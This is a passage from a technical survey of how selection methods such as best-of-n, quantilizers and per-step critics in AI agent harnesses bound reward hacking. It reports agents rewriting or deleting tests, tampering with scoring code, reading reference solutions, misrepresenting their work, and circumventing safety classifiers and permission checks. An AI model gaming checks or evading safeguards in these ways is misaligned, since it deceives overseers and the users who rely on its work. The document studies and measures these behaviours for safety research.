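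The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, so the theorem does not apply directly to any real language model. But it gives reason to doubt that better imitation will eventually solve the problem, since even a perfect reasoner must assign some probability to possibilities that the data has not excluded.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model, a version of Mixtral-8x7B trained only to predict text. They set up a conversation in which Mixtral wrote a student's lines and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote a teacher's. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, between 0 and 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

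The agent also started from Mixtral's probabilities, and its design kept its total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation within a fixed budget. The researchers trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to stay silent. The student often stayed silent in response, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget on the first few empty turns. By then silence was an established pattern in the transcript, and continuing it used almost none of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more reward, into the 256 tokens. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for all of these changes, and they fell silent less consistently.

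An automated judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the untrained Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but the share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore still allow a complete change of behaviour.

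The experiment is good evidence that optimization can lock a model into a simple pattern within a small KL budget, but weaker evidence that the pattern came from the imitator's uncertainty. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues judge it implausible, without having counted, that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. Web text contains many broken and repetitive transcripts, so Mixtral may have learned some of this behaviour from its data. They also acknowledge that they did not confirm the link between high reward and simplicity, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

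### Whether this applies to a few samples

The first step of the argument applies fully to best-of-n and quantilizers. Both limit how much more likely an action can become relative to the imitator, but not relative to the person. If, in some unfamiliar situation, the person never takes an action and the imitator takes it 5% of the time, best-of-10 can select it up to about 40% of the time.

Accurate imitation would put a limit on this. Let ε be the KL divergence from the person to the imitator over a whole attempt, which is the direction that training keeps small. Sort all possible attempts into those the person might produce and those the person never would. By the data-processing inequality, this sorting can't increase the divergence, so if the imitator gives the second group a total probability of h, then −log(1 − h) ≤ ε. Best-of-n therefore returns something the person would never do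 with probability at most

n(1 − e^(−ε))

ε adds up over the length of the attempt. At an average of 0.00001 nats per token, an attempt of 5,000 tokens has ε = 0.05, and the bound allows best-of-10 to do something inhuman up to 49% of the time. At 0.001 nats per token, it allows the imitator alone to do so 99% of the time. Real models are probably further from their data than that, so an agent's designer can't take useful reassurance from the bound.

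The third step mostly does not carry over, because best-of-n and quantilizers limit each candidate's density ratio as well as the KL divergence. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the KL divergence allowed to the 10-nat agents, and about 1.3 billion to reach that allowed to the 20-nat agents. Using a small number of samples protects against behaviour to which the imitator assigns a very low probability, but does little against behaviour to which it mistakenly assigns a fairly high one.

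### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead of the limit. Their imitator keeps every hypothesis about the person that still has reasonable weight. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help.

Suppose three hypotheses about a programmer remain:

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Third hypothesis | Imitator |
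|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the function | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Add a log message | 30% | 40% | 33% | 30% |
| Delete the tests | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

If the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A KL limit measured from this imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the person. The same property bounds best-of-n sampling from the imitator, which makes an action at most n times as likely as it is under the imitator, and so at most n times as likely as it is for the person. Actions the person would never take therefore keep zero probability.

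The imitator would ask for help often at first, but less as it learned. An earlier theorem by Cohen and others shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The probability can therefore exceed 1%, or any other fixed level, only a finite number of times.

Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might make the same mistake. The method would also keep a system from trying things no person would attempt, even when it could safely do better than people that way.

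Some harnesses could adopt a crude version of the idea now. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to stop and flag a task for a human when its tests contradicted its instructions. On multi-file projects, this cut the rate of passing by a shortcut from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The option comes with no guarantee, because the agent decides when to use it.

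### What reinforcement learning does to the base

After training a model to imitate people, developers of coding agents also reward it for passing tests. This makes it far better at coding but weakens the argument that it behaves like a person.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models and found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% relative to the starting rate. The average increase across the pairs was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings. The smallest increase was in a pair whose starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained by reinforcement learning.

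All four starting models had already received some training beyond text prediction, so the comparison doesn't show how a purely pretrained model would behave. It also doesn't separate a model's willingness to game a task from its ability to do so. Some of the starting models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to game them, so a low rate of gaming on those tasks is not evidence that these models are trustworthy.

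Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, traced one way a model can learn to cheat. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle with an editable file of tests, so a model can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the tests. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to eight instruction-tuned models, only two learned to cheat. They then trained the other models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the tests, about 1.2% of them by cheating. The models still hardly ever cheated after this imitation training. But after reinforcement learning was added, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 85% of its attempts under ordinary random sampling, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained the same way, stayed near zero.

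The commenter on Jermyn's post also suggested training a student model on filtered outputs to avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling. This is risky because a filter that keeps whatever passes the tests also keeps outputs that passed by cheating. The student may show no cheating when tested and still be much easier for later training to corrupt.

Training a model to have good values does not reliably prevent this either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, towards a particular character, based on rules in one version and on values in another. It then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments that could be gamed. The character training did not prevent gaming on new tasks.

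### How often agents game a task in one attempt

Most published rates come from tasks with no honest way to succeed, such as Zhong and colleagues' altered coding tasks, where every pass is a shortcut. An attempt in their study can include up to ten submissions, with feedback between them. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for impossible coding problems and impossible tasks in a graphical interface. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a result METR published in June 2025, when METR was finding that models such as o3 tampered with the code that timed or scored their work.

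Each of these sources reports how the rate changed with the wording of the prompt. In the table, the stricter prompt tells the agent not to game the task, or to use only intended methods:

| Source | Model and task | Looser prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, multi-file projects | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1, multi-file projects | 55% | 50% |
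| Zhong and colleagues | o3, short problems | over 85% | 33% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview, graphical interface | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| MIRI, citing METR | METR's test of June 2025 | 80% | 95% |

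The stricter prompt usually helped, but in two rows the rate went up. Designers can't assume that an instruction against gaming makes the base distribution safer, so they have to measure its effect on their own model and task. Nearly all of these rates are high enough that a tenfold limit guarantees nothing.

Models appear to behave much better on ordinary work. Anthropic found cases where Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases where it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. The count covers only circumvention of safeguards, not gaming in general. A completion is a single model output, so an attempt with 100 completions could have up to a 1% chance of including such a case. That is still far below the rates on impossible tasks, as is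 the 2% rate of serious misrepresentation that Zhang found in real coding sessions.

Gui's tests fall between these extremes because the tasks were hard but possible. Gui ran each model three times on each task and recorded any ways it hunted for a ready-made answer. On the ten tasks from two projects, FFmpeg and LLVM, MiniMax M3.1 Flash hunted for the answer in nine. Kimi K2.7 did something that might count in only one, where it inspected installed packages, a normal step for that task. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same on that task and nothing suspicious on the other 19 in the full set. The environment contained no answers to find, so none of these attempts at gaming could succeed, but they show that current models differ greatly in how often they try, even with the same harness and prompt.

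The evidence on task difficulty is mixed. Gui saw more attempts at shortcuts on harder tasks, but Zhong and colleagues found that agents passed the contradictory version of a task more often when the original task was easy. They suggest that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code. Both findings can be true if difficulty makes an agent more inclined to look for a shortcut but less able to make one work.

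Any measured rate also depends on how well the reviewers detect gaming. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to review attempts already known to be gamed. The models caught 86% to 89% on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on multi-file projects, where agents sometimes gave plausible excuses such as compatibility with older software. But *EvilGenie* reports that, in unambiguous cases, an AI judge was highly effective and additional hidden tests improved detection very little. If a judge catches half of all gaming and the measured rate is 2%, the true rate is 4%, and the upper limit on the best-of-10 rate is 40% instead of 20%.

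### Choosing between the bases

A good base model must rarely game the tests, but it must also solve the task often enough for selection to find a working solution. For example, a pretrained model might repair a certain bug honestly in 0.1% of attempts and game the tests in 0.01%, while a model trained further by reinforcement learning might repair it honestly in 50% and game the tests in 5%. The pretrained model games the tests 500 times less often, but a quantilizer needs a q of about 0.001 to get a passing candidate from it, which allows gaming to become 1,000 times as likely. A q of 0.5 is enough for the other model, which allows gaming to become only twice as likely. The limit on gaming is therefore 10% for both models.

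When the score records only whether the tests pass, the important quantity is the ratio of gamed passes to honest ones. Reinforcement learning makes the base distribution worse if it raises this ratio and better if it lowers it. Measurements on impossible tasks can't show which happens, because those tasks have no honest passes. A direct test would give a pretrained model and its fully trained successor the same solvable bugs, draw enough attempts from each to get a fair number of passes, and have people check how many were real repairs.

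## How agent harnesses sample and select

Many coding agents work on a single attempt and revise it when a test fails, rather than selecting among candidates. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of agents' source code, found that six of the nine agents driven by a language model work this way, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Harnesses that do sample several candidates choose among complete attempts, next actions or written plans.

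### Complete attempts in separate sandboxes

The earlier bug-fixing example uses the most direct design. The harness runs the agent n times from the same prompt, each time in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the project and its software), and keeps the highest-scoring result.

*R2E-Gym* (2025) combines two scorers. A testing agent writes new tests for the bug and runs them on every patch, and a learned verifier reads each attempt and estimates the probability that it is correct. The harness keeps the patches that the verifier rates highest and removes any that break more of the project's existing tests than the others. It ranks the rest by the number of new tests they pass, using the verifier's estimate to break ties. With a 32-billion-parameter agent, one attempt solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and selection from 26 attempts solved 51.0%. With either scorer alone, the solve rate levelled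 off at about 43%.

*SWE-World* (2026) replaces the test run with a model that predicts the test report. Using these predictions to choose among eight attempts raised success on the same benchmark from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier learned verifiers reached about 59.5%.

A general-purpose model can also do the judging. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grade attempts in pairs on a 20-point scale. They average all 20 grades, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, instead of using the single grade it would print, so two attempts almost never tie. The harness compares every attempt with a few leading ones and keeps the one with the best record. With five attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, success rose from 83.1% to 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

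Agents that operate a desktop produce long series of screenshots, which are hard to compare. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) turned each attempt into a short narrative of what every action changed and had GPT-5 choose among ten of them. The success rate on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark rose from 62.6% to 69.9%.

A candidate can also come from a team of agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents on twelve tasks, including formal proofs and code for graphics chips. Keeping the best result from ten teams of ten beat using 100 independent agents on ten of the tasks. They argue that independent agents produce many results with a low average, while a single large team produces only one, which leaves nothing to select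 from.

Some commercial tools run parallel attempts and let the user choose. Codex can produce several responses to one task, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. Cursor, a code editor, has a command that gives the same task to several models, each in its own checkout of the project. According to Cursor's announcement, a parent agent comments on the results, and the user picks one or asks the agent to merge parts of several.

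### Choosing each action

A harness can instead select before every step:

1. Sample n possible next actions from the current history, without running them.
2. Ask a critic, usually a language model, to choose one.
3. Run that action, add its result to the history, and repeat.

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested this on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. One model proposed the actions, and a stronger one (Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) picked the action most likely to make real progress:

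| Model proposing actions | One action per step | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

In one task, no directory could hold more than 30 items. Three of Qwen's four unassisted runs put 330 folders of files in a single directory. With eight candidates per step, two of the candidates at the decisive point contained a script, and Kimi-K3 rejected the one whose layout broke the limit.

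Some of this gain probably comes from the critics' greater ability. Both critics solve more than 80% of these tasks on their own, so a developer with access to one of them might do better to give it the task directly. Selection also used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens, even though attempts took 40% to 50% fewer steps.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) reduces cost by selecting among actions only where it seems useful. A small trained model scores each proposed action, and the agent runs the action if its score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the harness samples alternatives and runs the highest-scoring one. It did this at fewer than 4% of steps. On SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax-M2.7 improved from 75.5% to 77.2% at 9% extra cost, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 72.6% to 74.3% at 13% extra cost, excluding the small model's computation. Having the agent itself compare three actions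 at every step more than tripled the cost and improved results by almost nothing. The improvements from *SWE-VERIFIER* are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence for the cost saving is stronger.

Tree search looks further ahead by trying several actions from a promising state, rating where each one leads, and returning to whichever state now looks best. *Agent Alpha* (2026) applies tree search to computer use, with five actions per expansion and up to 20 rounds. With GPT-5-mini, it succeeded on 64.3% of tasks when its judge compared actions with one another and on 58.0% when the judge rated them separately. Returning to an earlier state requires a saved copy of the environment, which Bhandari and colleagues consider impractical in many settings.

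*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) compared these designs on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 55.8% correctly in one attempt. Choosing among four complete attempts gave 63.0%, and choosing among four actions at every step gave 58.8%. One form of tree search gave no improvement. Choosing among complete attempts beat choosing at every step by seven questions, which is weak evidence that it is better in general.

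### Choosing a written plan

A harness can also ask for n written plans, have a judge rank them, and carry out only the top-ranked one. Coder's *Best of N* documents a variant of this for its coding agent, Mux. When a user asks for the "best of 5", Mux does a little shared analysis, starts five sub-agents on the same question, and combines their work into one plan or review. Published measurements of the gain are much harder to find for plans than for attempts or actions. A judge has no test results for a plan, so a plan that skips the difficult part may look as good as one that solves it.

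### How often the harness finds a successful attempt

A harness that selects among complete attempts can succeed only if at least one attempt does, which sets an upper limit on its success rate. The table compares that limit with the rates harnesses achieved. The last column gives the improvement over a single attempt as a fraction of the improvement a perfect selector would have made.

| Source and benchmark | n | One attempt | Selected attempt | Any attempt | Share of possible gain |
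|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R2E-Gym*, SWE-bench Verified | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, GAIA | 4 | 55.8% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 54% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, OSWorld | 4 | 62.6% | 66.5% | 74.7% | 32% |
| Kwok and colleagues, Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| Kwok and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
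| Zou and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% |
| Zou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% | 21% |

None of these scorers captured much more than half of the possible gain, and several captured a quarter or less. The stronger agents also had less to gain, since a perfect selector would have added only 7 to 9 points.

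More varied candidates do not necessarily help. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests, at least one of four attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 74.5% of tasks, and the judge's choice succeeded on 69.9%. When four different models made one attempt each, at least one succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, but the judge's choice succeeded on only 68.4%. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in four kinds of task. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one success by about half on average, but the success rate after selection lagged behind this share and sometimes fell.

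Part of the gap comes from errors in benchmark scoring. On 159 OSWorld tasks, GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures. The judge picked a success on 78% of these tasks, while the overall success rates imply that a random pick would have been right about 62% of the time. People checked the judge's 35 apparent mistakes and found that 23 of the chosen attempts had done the task correctly in a way the benchmark's script did not recognize.

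### Tests that pass wrong patches

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a paper first known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, explained why more attempts cannot make up for weak tests. Suppose that a fraction p of attempts are correct, that all of these pass, and that a fraction f of the incorrect ones pass too. A harness that keeps sampling until something passes returns a correct result with probability

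p/(p + f(1 − p))

This formula does not include the number of attempts. With p = 20% and f = 10%, the result is 71%, so a stronger model that succeeds 75% of the time in one attempt beats the weaker one no matter how many attempts the weaker one makes.

Extra attempts can also do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks in 50% of attempts and never solves the other half. Suppose also that 5% of wrong attempts pass the check, and that a right submission gains one point and a wrong one loses one. The average score per task is 0.21 with one attempt and 0.34 with up to four. It falls to 0.25 with up to ten, because most of the later passes are wrong answers to the impossible tasks. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

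*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured f for 17 models on short programming problems, using a larger set of tests to check which programs were correct. The rate ranged from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes that simple tests miss. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so their passing programs can still be more reliable. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and f is 1.5%, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and f is 31%, about 5% are wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

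Scores with an adjustable threshold are easier to correct. Iyengar found that, at a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models let through more of a stronger model's wrong answers than a weaker model's. When he set the threshold separately for each answering model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 let through more of the stronger model's wrong answers. A harness that relies on such a threshold must therefore be recalibrated whenever its agent changes.

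On most problems in R2E-Gym, fewer than 20% of the new tests written by agents distinguished the leading correct patches from the leading wrong ones. Some tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. These were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests on a small share of problems. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) scores each patch with tests written in other runs, and on 304 of 495 tasks at least two different patches tied for the best score. The patches it chose solved 34 fewer tasks than perfect selection would have.

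### Judges and confident reports

A judge that reads an agent's account of its own work may mistake the agent's confidence for success. *R2E-Gym* shows its learned verifier approving an incorrect attempt while attending mostly to passages where the agent said the fix worked. But the account also contains useful evidence, since success after selection dropped from 42.8% to 37.6% when the researchers trained a verifier on the final patches alone. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which selects among terminal commands, gives its verifier the task, the history and the proposed commands, but not the reasoning that produced them.

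The judge that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used was biased toward more detailed narratives. In some attempts, a coding helper finished the task in one step, so the narrative was short. In others, the main agent did not notice the helper's changes and overwrote them with a series of mouse actions. These attempts failed, but the judge preferred their longer narratives.

Finer grading removes ties but doesn't necessarily give the judge better information. Kwok and colleagues describe two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which properly checked that the new query gave the same answer as the old one. A judge using a five-point scale gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 trials. The average score on a 20-point scale was higher for the correct attempt in 77 trials and for the wrong one in 23.

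Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call changed success on those problems by no more than 0.3 points. On a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the majority vote added 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

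There is less evidence on whether judges favour their own model's work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found that models were generally better judges of their own attempts than GPT-5 was, and suggests that a model finds its own way of working easier to assess. However, one of its measures is the share of correct attempts that a judge approves, and a judge that approved everything would get a perfect score on it. Favouritism could therefore explain part of the finding.

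Such a bias matters most when different models compete. If all n attempts come from one model, adding the same bonus to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used GPT-5 to choose between its own attempts and those of Claude Opus 4.5, and the mixture did better than either model alone. Any favouritism was too weak to cancel this benefit, but measuring it would require repeating the selection with a different judge.

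A critic that rewards progress might also favour shortcuts. Bhandari and colleagues had an AI reviewer check all 2,300 passing attempts in their study for gaming. It flagged 0.9% of those made without selection and 0.7% of those made with it. Only four of the flagged attempts came from the unselected runs, so the study could have missed a moderate increase or decrease in gaming. In one case the critic caused the gaming by repeatedly choosing actions that downloaded the benchmark's repository and read the reference solution.

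### Whether real candidates satisfy the bounds

Best-of-n's density ratio is at most n even if the candidates are not independent, because the proof only adds up each attempt's chance of producing a given candidate. But similarity between attempts reduces the benefit of sampling, since near-copies give the harness little to choose from.

Differences in difficulty between problems also reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. One small model in Iyengar's data solved mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a success 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Among software agents, 175 systems all failed to solve the same 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, though faulty tests may explain some of those failures.

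When the attempts come from different models, the limit is the sum of the models' separate probabilities. If one model tampers with tests in 20% of its attempts and three others each do so in 1%, choosing among one attempt from each could return tampering up to 23% of the time. Merging attempts removes the limit, because the merged result may be something none of the models would have produced alone. This applies to Cursor's option to combine implementations and to the plans Mux puts together.

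The limit also assumes that attempts cannot affect one another. An agent that finds another attempt's half-finished work is no longer sampling from the original base distribution. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) runs each candidate in its own copy of the environment so that file edits and installed packages do not carry over to other candidates. Cursor's separate checkouts isolate the project files, but not a database or online account that all the runs can reach. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that even agents on separate virtual machines can interfere with each other through shared email, cloud storage or shopping carts.

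Discarding an attempt does not undo its side effects. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of sending a harmful email, running 100 attempts gives a 9.5% chance that at least one is sent, whichever result the harness keeps. Picking at random from the best 10 of 100 attempts limits the density ratio of the selected attempt to 10, but all 100 have already run. Drawing more samples to soften selection is therefore a bad idea when each sample is a complete attempt with real side effects.

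Choosing among proposed actions or plans avoids this problem because the harness runs only the chosen one. Bhandari and colleagues argue that it is also more practical on a user's own computer, which is itself the sandbox and cannot easily be copied n times.

### Rules that do not take the highest score

None of these harnesses passes over its highest-scoring candidate to reduce gaming. A few accept a candidate without looking for the best one, mainly to save time or money.

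At most steps, Zou and colleagues' harness runs the first proposed action because its score reaches the threshold. If a fraction v of proposals fall below the threshold and the harness then samples m alternatives, an action's density ratio at that step is at most 1 + vm, because the action can be chosen either as the first proposal or as one of the alternatives. With two alternatives and v = 3.5%, the limit is 1.07, compared with 3 for always choosing the best of three. The protection is weaker in unusual situations where most proposals score badly, because v is then close to 1.

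*PatchIsland* (2026), a system that repairs security flaws, runs several agents and takes the first valid patch. Its developers noticed that some agents quickly produced patches that were not real repairs, for instance by removing the faulty function. When all the agents started together, the system tended to select these patches. PatchIsland therefore gives priority to agents that are more likely to produce correct patches. Taking the first acceptable result selects less strongly for high scores but also selects for speed, which in this case favoured bad patches.

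*Agent Alpha* uses a tree search that normally values a state by the best outcome found beyond it. Using the average outcome instead cut the success rate from 64.3% to 45.4%. The average includes the results of poor actions that the agent has tried and would not choose again, so this is only weak evidence that picking at random among good final candidates would also lower success.

Iyengar studied harnesses in which a verifier accepts or rejects each attempt and the harness picks at random from those accepted. If the verifier accepts a fraction s of attempts, no density ratio exceeds 1/s, as with a quantilizer whose q equals s. On stored attempts from R2E-Gym's agent, the right acceptance threshold depended on n, the number of attempts. With a single attempt, submitting only patches that the verifier rated at least 50% likely to be correct lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the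 verifier rejected some good patches and left nothing else to submit. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a small set of labelled attempts, chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. A verifier that ranks attempts well may still be poor at deciding which to accept, and *SWE-RM* (2025) recommends checking its accuracy and calibration as well as the gain from selection.

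## Selecting once or at every step

The bounds so far cover a single choice, such as picking one finished attempt out of ten. An agent may take dozens of actions in one task, and a harness can apply a selection rule to each action. In the worst case, the bounds for the individual steps multiply together. Keeping the combined bound small requires extra assumptions about how harm arises.

### Two games

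Taylor illustrated the problem with two separate games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives it as a score. The base distribution makes every number equally likely.

A quantilizer with q = 12.5% that plays each game separately picks both numbers at random from the range 0.875 to 1. If it instead chooses the two numbers together, it picks from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5, such as 0.6 and 0.95.

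Now suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. One base pair in 64 meets that condition. Quantilizing the games separately always meets it, so harm becomes 64 times as likely. Quantilizing the pair makes harm only 8 times as likely:

| Rule | Average total score | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1.00 | 1.6% |
| Pair together, q = 12.5% | 1.67 | 12.5% |
| Each game separately, q = 12.5% | 1.88 | 100% |
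| Each game separately, q = 35% | 1.65 | 12.5% |

The third rule scores highest because it selects twice, with a factor of 8 each time. The last row shows that separate choices can stay within the limit of 8 if each one is milder, with almost no loss of score. On longer tasks, each selection must be much milder. To stay within a limit of 200 over 50 steps, a quantilizer could raise an action's probability by at most 11% at each step, so it could discard only the worst tenth of the actions.

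### Harm that adds up and harm that doesn't

Taylor also gave an assumption under which separate choices are acceptable, which is that the total cost is the sum of a cost from each game. Quantilizing each game then raises each cost by at most a factor of 1/q, so the total also rises by at most a factor of 1/q. With q = 12.5%, the limit is a factor of 8, regardless of the number of games.

The harm in the example above is not additive, because a high number in one game causes no harm unless the number in the other is high too. Taylor's second example is an extreme case. Each minute, a trading program either buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trader sells at exactly the right minutes, the file will contain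 the source code of a hostile AI.

Each trade in that message had a base probability of 50%, so the trader only doubled the probability of each one. If costs were additive, the trader would be at most twice as harmful as one that flipped coins. But the exact sequence had a base probability of 2^−1,000,000. Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently would not produce this message. Assuming additive costs is still dangerous, because it would lead someone to approve a trader that did produce it.

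Taylor's games are also independent, so the first choice does not affect the second. An agent's actions do affect what it can do next, and additive costs are then not enough to keep harm within the limit for a single choice. Suppose an agent gives itself write access to the test files in 10% of cases, and with that access it deletes a failing test 10% of the time. Only the deletion does harm, so the costs are additive, and the base chance of harm is 1%. If a judge favours both actions, best-of-4 at each step raises each probability from 10% to 34%. The chance of harm rises to about 12%, well above the fourfold limit of 4% for a single choice.

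### Fifty steps

If an agent takes 50 steps and uses best-of-4 at each one, a particular run can become up to 4⁵⁰ times as likely. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and best-of-4 can multiply each of those by up to 4.

Beirami and colleagues bound the KL divergence for this kind of selection, which they call blockwise best-of-n. In their setting, a model writes text in blocks, and a rule keeps the best of n versions of each block before the model continues. The argument works for an agent's actions too:

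1. The logarithm of a run's density ratio is the sum of the logarithms for its steps.
2. Whatever has happened before, each step adds on average at most log n − (n − 1)/n, the limit for a single best-of-n choice.
3. The KL divergence of the whole run is therefore at most that amount times the expected number of steps.

The results of tool calls add nothing to the bound, because the environment responds to a given action in the same way with or without selection. The bound assumes that the model draws the n proposals independently, given the same history. It holds regardless of how accurately unfinished work is scored.

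The table compares this rule with selection among whole runs:

| Rule | Actions sampled | KL limit (nats) | Density-ratio limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 at each of 50 steps | 200 | 31.8 | 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰ |
| Best-of-4 whole runs | 200 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Best-of-200 whole runs | 10,000 | 4.3 | 200 |

A limit of 10³⁰ gives no protection against anything with a realistic chance of happening. The KL limit gives little more protection, because a divergence of 31.8 nats is enough to make an event with a base probability of one in 65 trillion certain. A divergence of 4.3 nats can do this only for events with a base probability of at least 1.4%.

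The bound uses the expected number of steps with selection, which may differ from the number without it. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, best-of-4 at each step shortened K2-Horizon's runs from about 70 steps to 41, so the KL bound for those runs is about 26 nats instead of 44.

### Why the worst case can mislead

For one common kind of gaming, selecting at each step is less dangerous than choosing among 200 whole runs, even though these limits suggest it is far more dangerous.

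Suppose that each action the agent proposes has a 0.1% chance of being an exploit, such as overwriting the test file, and that the exploit always gets the highest score. Without selection, the chance that a 50-step run contains the exploit is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. With best-of-4 at each step, the agent uses the exploit if it appears in any of the 200 proposals. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, which is less than 4 times the chance without selection.

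Best-of-4 among whole runs also gives 18%, since it samples the same number of actions and one exploit is enough for the run containing it to be selected. Best-of-200 among whole runs samples 10,000 actions and returns an exploit more than 99.99% of the time. Its density-ratio limit of 200 allows this, because 200 times 5% is more than 100%.

Selecting at each step increases the risk only modestly here because one bad action is enough to cause harm, so the increases from separate steps don't multiply. If the base chance of a bad action is at most p in every situation the agent can reach, selecting among n proposals at each of T steps gives a total chance of at most nTp, which is 20% in this example. The limit p must hold even in unusual situations that the agent reaches only because of selection. In the write-access example, the agent had a 10% chance of deleting a test once it had access,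 so a low average rate would have been misleading.

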